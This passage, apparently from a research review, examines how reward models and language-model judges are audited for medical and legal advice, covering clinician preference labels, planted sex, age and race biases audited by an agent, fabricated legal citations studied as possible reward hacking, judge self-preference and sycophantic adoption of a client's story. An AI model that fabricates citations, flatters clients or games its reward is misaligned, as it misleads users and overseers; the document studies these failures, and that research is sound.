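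Preference looks like a worse guide to harmlessness when whole models are compared. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, had the highest rate of harmlessness failures of the 12 models listed, at 18.0%. Llama 3.3 70B was second to last in preference and failed 6.8% of the time. Across all 12, the rank correlation between place in the preference ranking and failure rate is about 0.06, which is practically zero. (A chart in the paper gives −0.64, which doesn't fit the listed rates.) However, the models answered different questions. Some had to interpret images of heart tracings, a task on which 86.9% of answers failed for accuracy. The comparisons in which one clinician scored two answers are better evidence because both answers were to the same question.

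Elhassan and colleagues also tried a correction that developers could apply to preference data. They reversed a clinician's choice whenever the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This would change at most about 6% of the labels in the 5,168 comparisons and leave ties unchanged.

This audit of preference labels can clearly be carried out. But Elhassan and colleagues didn't plant a bias or train a reward model on the labels, so the audit can't show whether the ties lead to dangerous advice.

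### Language-model judges against two doctors

Many developers use a language model instead of clinicians to judge answers during training. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) compared five such judges with doctors. The researchers had trained an eight-billion-parameter model to recommend the next steps in a hospital patient's care. Two orthopaedic surgeons assessed its answers on spine cases, and two family doctors assessed them on obesity cases. In each comparison, the doctors saw an answer from the new model and one from another model, without knowing which was which.

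The five judges then compared the same answers. Nagar and colleagues measured how often each judge matched the doctors' verdict when both doctors agreed:

| Judge | Agreement, spine | Agreement, obesity | Kappa, spine | Kappa, obesity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 64.9% | 85.7% | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.4% | 85.0% | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% | 84.2% | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.4% | 78.2% | 0.03 | 0.51 |
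| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 69.2% | 0.02 | 0.40 |

*Kappa* measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The surgeons chose the new model in 86% to 94% of their comparisons, so a rule of always choosing it would probably have matched them more often than any of the five judges did, even though such a rule can't tell good answers from bad ones. MedGemma's 78.4% is therefore much less impressive than it looks. Kappa is also hard to estimate when the doctors nearly always choose the same side, so the judges need further tests on such cases before anyone relies on them, but the spine figures don't show that they are useless.

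GPT-5 agreed with the doctors least in both groups. When one of the two answers was its own, it chose that answer every time. The surgeons preferred the new model in 85.6% of those comparisons, and the family doctors were evenly split. A policy trained with GPT-5 as its judge could therefore earn reward by writing more like GPT-5, even if doctors didn't find the advice better.

The two groups of doctors also disagreed about how thorough the answers should be. The new model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters in testing, compared with about 3,000 for GPT-5. The surgeons valued this thoroughness because missing something could amount to negligence. The family doctors wanted the main answer first and considered exhaustive medical testing a poor use of limited resources. Whether a preference for length is a flaw thus depends on the specialty, so a clinician from the relevant specialty should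 design the counterfactual pairs.

Nagar and colleagues tried to improve the judges on a related task, deciding whether an answer meets each item on a list of criteria. Adding five worked examples to the prompt made almost no difference here. Qwen3-32B matched the doctors on 76.7% of items with and without the examples. MedGemma's agreement rose from 77.3% to 77.7%, but its kappa fell from 0.42 to 0.40.

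Nagar and colleagues trained their model with rewards from a judge, Qwen3-32B, so their study comes closer to testing prediction than Elhassan and colleagues' does. The judge agreed only moderately with the doctors on the criteria (kappa 0.42), but the surgeons preferred the trained model to the model before this training in 89.5% of comparisons, and the family doctors preferred it in 62.7%. Training with an imperfect judge can apparently still improve medical answers overall.

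The doctors' comments also describe serious faults in the trained model. It sometimes proposed new drugs without mentioning those the patient was already taking, gave too little weight to old age, or recommended aggressive treatment for heart attacks it had inferred from weak evidence. Attributing these faults to the reward would require knowing how often the starting model made the same mistakes.

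Results from one judge also can't show whether closer agreement with doctors leads to a better policy. Testing this requires several judges and a separate policy trained with each. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained a model with each of five judges on medical questions. Comparing those models' HealthBench scores with each judge's agreement with doctors would directly test whether agreement predicts a better policy.

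### Reward models that check each step

A *process reward model* scores each step of a model's reasoning, as well as or instead of the final answer. This is useful in medicine, where reasoning can skip an allergy check and still reach the right diagnosis. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such models find clinical errors. It has 6,500 test questions, each with a correct chain of medical reasoning and a corrupted one. The researchers planted errors of 14 kinds, which 86 physicians reviewed. Because the researchers knew which steps were wrong, they could test detection directly.

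A reward model can fail by missing errors or by rejecting correct steps. These are results on the corrupted chains:

| Model | Wrong steps detected | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% |
| Meditron3-8B, a medical model | 9.7% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on similar errors | 75.7% | 95.2% |

Overall accuracy would hide the difference between the two models. About a third of the steps in a corrupted chain are wrong, so Meditron3-8B is right about 67% of the time even though it misses nine errors in ten. QwQ-32B is right only about 40% of the time, and it finds most errors only because it rejects nearly every step. An audit of a medical reward model should therefore report both how often the model catches wrong steps and how often it rejects correct ones.

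Even the trained Qwen3-8B missed many omissions. It detected 97.5% of steps with a wrong number, but only 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. Omissions are probably harder to detect because they leave no false statement in the text. Training on examples with missing safety checks raised detection of that error by about 20 percentage points, but it also raised the share of fully correct chains with a false alarm by 1.6 points. These results suggest building counterfactual pairs by removing a warning from a good answer, as well as by adding suspicious features to an ordinary one.

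A reward model's success in another subject was a poor guide to its performance in medicine. The best maths-trained model in the comparison detected only 31.7% of the wrong medical steps. The medical reward model, however, ranked fourth of ten on two tests of mathematical reasoning, even though the other nine were trained on maths.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether their trained reward model could choose among 64 answers to the same medical exam question. In five of six settings, taking its top-scoring answer was less accurate than taking the most common answer. Using its scores to weight the votes helped a little, raising accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points. This is some evidence that a reward model can find most planted errors and still be a weak guide when a procedure selects the answers it scores highest. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones language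 models make by themselves.

### Planted biases about sex, age and race

The most direct test of a bias audit in medicine examines trained policies instead of reward models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions to give it one of three biases:

- diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, whatever the evidence
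- recommending aggressive treatment for young patients
- choosing low doses or mild medication for Asian patients

They made many versions of each model with different training methods and kept the 163 in which the bias had taken hold.

An AI agent based on Gemma 4 then investigated each model. Wang and colleagues told the agent that the model answered medical questions and might or might not be biased, but not which kind of bias to look for. They gave it ten of the model's answers. Three showed the bias, two came from cases with the relevant trait changed, and five answered ordinary questions. The groups had similar accuracy, so the agent could not find the bias by looking for what the wrong answers had in common. The agent could then write its own cases and question the model for up to 15 turns.

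At the end, the agent described any bias it had found, and another language model scored the description from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues report average scores rather than a success rate. The agent did best on race, less well on sex and worst on age. The models' written reasoning largely explains the order:

| Planted bias | Models audited | Biased answers whose reasoning used the trait | Average turns the agent used |
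|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | 79% | 3.1 |
| Sex | 59 | 44% | 3.3 |
| Age | 43 | 9% | 4.1 |

Across all the models, the share of reasoning that used the trait correlated at 0.79 with the agent's score. The audit worked best when the bias appeared openly in the text. When the bias wasn't open, the agent seldom used its extra turns to test other explanations.

Tools for reading or changing the model's activations helped on race but not consistently on the other biases. Pushing activations towards "honesty" lowered the average score on age by 0.21. Once, it made the model write that a patient was taking lithium when the case mentioned a different drug. The agent then searched for a bias involving lithium and never tested the effect of the patient's age. AuditBench found the same problem with this technique in general chat.

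Some biased reasoning also sounded medically plausible. One model chose the lowest dose for an Asian man on the grounds that genetic differences might affect how he processed the drug. That is true of some drugs, so an auditor needs clinical knowledge to tell a valid reason from an excuse.

The conditions favoured the auditor, because three of its ten examples already showed the bias. Every audited model was biased, so the false-alarm rate could not be measured. False alarms could be the bigger problem in real medical models, where most differences in advice between patients may be justified.

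The training results also show how far each bias spread to other patients. Wang and colleagues measured how often a model chose the biased answer when the patient had the trait and when they changed only that trait. The table gives average rates for models trained with direct preference optimisation, including those in which the bias didn't fully take hold, and the leakage ratios they imply:

| Bias | Patients with the trait, before and after | Other patients, before and after | Leakage ratio |
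|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 4.4% → 85.7% | 2.4% → 2.3% | about 0 |
| Race | 25.6% → 64.7% | 24.4% → 26.0% | 0.05 |
| Age | 29.6% → 62.7% | 22.8% → 33.7% | 0.39 |

A quarter of the training examples showed the model a normal answer for a patient who lacked the trait. These contrasting examples seem to have kept the biases about sex and race from spreading. The age bias still spread to older patients, for whom models also chose aggressive treatment more often. Each rate comes from only 50 test questions, so the ratio of 0.39 is rough. But an audit that compared young patients with old ones after training would have underestimated the change, because the rate of aggressive treatment rose for both groups.

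## Do they work for legal advice?

Developers can run the same audits on legal advice as on medical advice, but they have even less evidence that the audits detect known biases or predict the effects of training. Legal answers depend more on place and time than medical answers do. A tenant may have a right in one state but not in another, and an amendment can make last year's correct answer wrong.

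### What a legal counterfactual pair must hold fixed

Suppose an invented Tenancy Act gives landlords 14 days to return a deposit. A tenant who moved out 20 days ago asks for advice, and developers score two answers that differ only in confidence:

- "You can probably recover the deposit, because the landlord missed the 14-day deadline."
- "You will recover the deposit, because the landlord missed the 14-day deadline."

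If the second answer scores 0.4 higher, the reward model favours the confident tone. Whether that is a fault depends on the facts in the prompt:

| Facts | Better answer |
|---|---|
| The Act has no exceptions and nobody disputes the dates | "You will" is reasonable |
| The landlord disputes the moving date | "You can probably" |
| An amendment extended the deadline to 30 days before the tenant left | Neither |
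| The home is in a state without such a deadline | Neither |
| The client is the landlord | Neither, since the client needs a warning |

The prompt therefore has to state the jurisdiction, the date, the client's position and any disputed facts, and the rewrite must not change them. A language model asked to make the advice sound more confident might delete the condition "if you moved out before July", and the score difference would then reflect legal accuracy as well as tone. Developers should also fix the type of document, because a court pleading can properly be more one-sided than private advice to the same client.

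Adding an authority to the advice requires more than two versions. These score changes are invented:

| Sentence added to the advice | Change a good reward model would make | Change in this example |
|---|---|---|
| A binding case that supports it | Rise | +0.6 |
| A case that a higher court had already overruled | Fall | +0.5 |
| A case that doesn't exist | Fall | +0.5 |
| A sentence of the same length without a citation | Little or none | +0.1 |

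This reward model adds about 0.4 for the appearance of a citation and only 0.1 for its validity. An audit that tested only the binding case would have missed the problem. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the invented case by $e^5$, or about 148.

Language models can also trust false authority when they answer legal questions. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models misleadingly edited legal and medical texts. The legal edits changed dates, the scope of a rule or the relationship between two laws. The models often failed to recognise misleading legal sources, and larger models resisted the edits less well. The study tested models that answer questions, not reward models, but its edits could supply counterfactual pairs. For example, developers could change only the date on which a law took effect and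 check whether an answer that relies on the changed date loses points.

### Fabricated citations across stages of training

If a reward model favours citations without checking them, training could encourage a model to invent cases. Naboulsi (2026) examined whether patterns of fabrication matched this explanation in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, and registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

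The study used 900 questions, split equally between US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. In each field, a third concerned well-known sources, a third obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct source. Twelve open models answered them under four prompts. The models came from three families, each with a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after direct preference optimisation and the final release.

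Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would increase most on questions about obscure sources. A model can rarely retrieve either an obscure source or one that doesn't exist, so a difference in fabrication between the two would suggest that lack of knowledge wasn't the only cause.

#### The registered and corrected analyses

A program looked up each citation in databases, and a language-model judge with web search then checked those the program had not confirmed. The registered analysis accepted every citation the program confirmed, but Naboulsi checked 20 of these by hand and found that eight were fabricated. The corrected analysis sent 6,852 of the accepted citations to the judge, which classified 27% of them as fabricated.

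| Estimate | Registered | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a fabricated citation, obscure sources, base model to final release | 4.5% to 49.8% | 4.8% to 56.7% |
| Answers with a fabricated citation, all three kinds of question, trained models, before and after a request for citations was added to the prompt | 31.7% to 57.2% | 34.2% to 73.7% |
| Extra rise per stage for obscure sources, compared with well-known ones (odds ratio) | 1.04 | 1.09 |

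Both analyses found that fabrication rose steeply with training, but neither found the predicted extra rise for obscure sources. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an extra rise of the size Naboulsi had planned for. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, and the extra rise still didn't appear.

The exact rates are less certain because only Naboulsi labelled citations by hand, and in that check about one in five of the judge's findings of fabrication was wrong.

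#### How law differed

The corrected coefficients imply these multipliers for the odds of a fabricated citation at each successive stage:

| Question | Academic | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known source | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Obscure source | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| No correct source | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Fabrication rose faster in law when a real source existed, but about equally fast in law and medicine when none did. For well-known sources, the difference between law and academic literature is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but that comparison was not one of the five main tests Naboulsi had registered for this experiment. The registered legal test measured whether the extra rise for obscure sources was different in law, and it showed no effect.

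The legal figures are also the least reliable. The judge could not use the case-law database that the program had searched. A quick web search may confirm that a case exists without confirming the volume and page in the citation, so the judge may have missed fabrications. About 9% of legal citations could not be verified, compared with less than 0.2% in the other fields. If these problems affected some training stages more than others, they could have changed the apparent difference between law and the other fields.

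#### Was the reward responsible?

The study can show that later versions of a model fabricate more and that asking for citations makes the problem worse, but not that a reward caused either effect, because no two models differed only in their reward. Trained models also follow instructions better, so when asked for two citations they may produce two, whether or not the citations are real.

The timing is also evidence against the reward being the main cause. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference optimisation, with no further rise in the final release. Most of the increase in log-odds therefore came during supervised fine-tuning. A preference for citations could still have influenced which examples developers chose for fine-tuning.

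Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without telling it which ones were real. It scored the final release's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs from a new model family. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, so the preference model was mostly rewarding quantity. This shows how a reward could track citation count instead of legal support, but not that the reward used to train any of these models did so.

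### Advice that adopts the client's story

According to *DLawBench* (2026), a test of multi-turn legal consultations, models may accept a client's account as fact and build a legal argument on it. This flatters the client even if the model never praises them or misquotes the law. The advice looks professional, and someone who sees only the client's side may find nothing wrong with it. *DLawBench* uses court records to judge whether the model examined the client's claims independently.

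Developers can look for this bias without knowing who should win. They can give a model the same facts twice, once with the tenant as client and once with the landlord, and ask for each client's chance of winning in court. If the model gives the tenant 80% and the landlord 70%, at least one estimate is too high, because they can't both win the same claim. To audit a reward model, developers can have it score a candid answer and a reassuring one for each client. If it scores the reassuring answer higher for both clients, it is probably rewarding agreement with the client.

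### What LegalRewardBench measures

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test of legal reward models. Its 1,331 preference pairs cover 41 tasks, grouped into knowledge, understanding, analysis, decision and writing. The tasks range from reciting a statute to predicting a prison sentence and drafting an indictment.

About 30 language models wrote the answers. Annotators with legal training wrote scoring criteria for each question, and a program or a language model applied them. Huang and colleagues selected pairs of answers whose scores clearly differed, then had five master's students in law check the preferences. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the student agreed with the automatic score.

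In a separate blind check of 5% of the pairs, human annotators agreed with each other about 80% of the time. Competent lawyers can disagree about how to weigh evidence or how cautious advice should be, so some of a reward model's "errors" may be defensible. Keeping only agreed pairs also removes many of the disputed questions where an audit would be most useful.

These are the accuracies of some of the 38 models tested, in per cent:

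| Model | Type | Overall | Knowledge | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General language model | 86.9 | 91.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | General language model | 83.7 | 93.0 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Trained to judge answers | 78.3 | 78.4 | 75.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 78.1 | 77.1 | 72.6 |
| LegalOne-8B | Legal language model | 74.7 | 83.5 | 54.8 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | Reward model | 62.6 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
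| Qwen3-0.6B | General language model | 55.4 | 56.2 | 56.5 |

LegalOne-8B did well on legal knowledge but little better than chance at judging legal writing, so knowing the law was not enough.

Huang and colleagues did not calculate how well rank on a general benchmark predicts rank on this one. General preference training seems to have helped a little with law. Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% before preference training and 78.1% as a Skywork reward model, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 67.4% to 70.9%. Huang and colleagues conclude that this training transfers poorly to law because large general models beat the dedicated reward models, but the dedicated models were much smaller.

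Giving Qwen3-8B a reference answer raised its accuracy as a judge to 82.3%, whereas training it on 39,000 legal preference pairs produced 79.0% in the better of two versions. Developers who use a language model as a legal judge should therefore supply the correct law where they can.

#### Does the ranking predict better answers?

Huang and colleagues had ten of the judges and reward models each choose among four answers from a small Qwen model, using 50 questions from each of two other Chinese legal benchmarks. Their ranking on this task almost matched their ranking on LegalRewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The best one raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3, and the worst lowered it slightly.

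This is better evidence of prediction than most medical audits provide. However, the question samples were small, and one of the two benchmarks also supplied 182 of LegalRewardBench's pairs. Like other tests that only select among answers, this one can't detect leakage.

#### The check for self-preference

In the medical comparison of judges, GPT-5 chose its own answer every time. Huang and colleagues checked for the same bias by measuring how often each model favoured its own answer, then subtracting how often the correct label did. The result was negative for every model listed, so overall none favoured its own answers more often than the correct labels did.

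A model can favor its own answers and still get a negative self-preference score. Suppose its own answer is better in 80% of pairs, and it chooses that answer in 90% of those pairs and in 30% of the pairs where it is worse. It then chooses its own answer 78% of the time, which gives a score of −2 points (78 − 80). Yet it is three times as likely to choose its own answer when that answer is worse (30%) as to reject it when it is better (10%). Reporting the two error rates separately would reveal this.

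### From one legal system to another

LegalRewardBench mainly covers Chinese law, so a high score doesn't show that a reward model can judge advice about an English lease or a US appeal. Skills such as putting events in order may carry over, but knowledge of statutes and sentencing often won't.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested transfer between two other countries. They trained models to prefer answers supported by the supplied documents, and to prefer refusals when the documents were insufficient. The legal questions concerned criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and language models labelled the preferences. The paper's benchmark is also called LegalRewardBench.

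An eight-billion-parameter Ministral model's accuracy on US housing law questions rose from 54.2% to 70.4% after training. Before training, it almost always preferred "yes", so it got every "yes" question right but only 0.3% of the "no" questions, a bias that its overall accuracy did not show. On US bar exam questions, its accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, which could be chance. Two Qwen models improved by less than 3 points on either test.

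Correct refusals in the Victorian data were often much shorter than unsupported answers, so a reward model could learn to prefer a certain length instead of learning when to refuse. Training on the original legal pairs raised Ministral's accuracy on the Victorian benchmark from 59.3% to 61.9%. After Franzone and colleagues rewrote answers to make their lengths more similar, training raised it to 81.8%. Developers therefore need to check whether a legal reward model is relying on length.

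### Late errors and missing training runs

Legal mistakes can take years to surface. A badly drafted contract clause may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute, and a client may learn of a missed deadline only when the other side raises it. Ratings collected right after a conversation can't reflect those outcomes, so they may reward clarity and reassurance instead.

The audit's own labels also go out of date. If changes in the law reversed the correct preference in 2% of pairs each year, the share of wrong labels after one year would be about as large as the 1.8-point gap between the two best models on LegalRewardBench. Each pair should therefore include the date and jurisdiction for which its label is correct, and a lawyer should recheck it when the law changes.

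No published study appears to have trained a policy against a legal reward model and measured leakage. Franzone and colleagues tested whether their models preferred better answers, but didn't test the quality of the models' own writing. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a grader rewarded wrong answers in domains including legal advice. Rewarding bad legal advice may therefore affect outputs far outside law. The experiments don't show how far the effects would spread from a smaller flaw, such as a preference for confident advice in an otherwise sound legal reward model.
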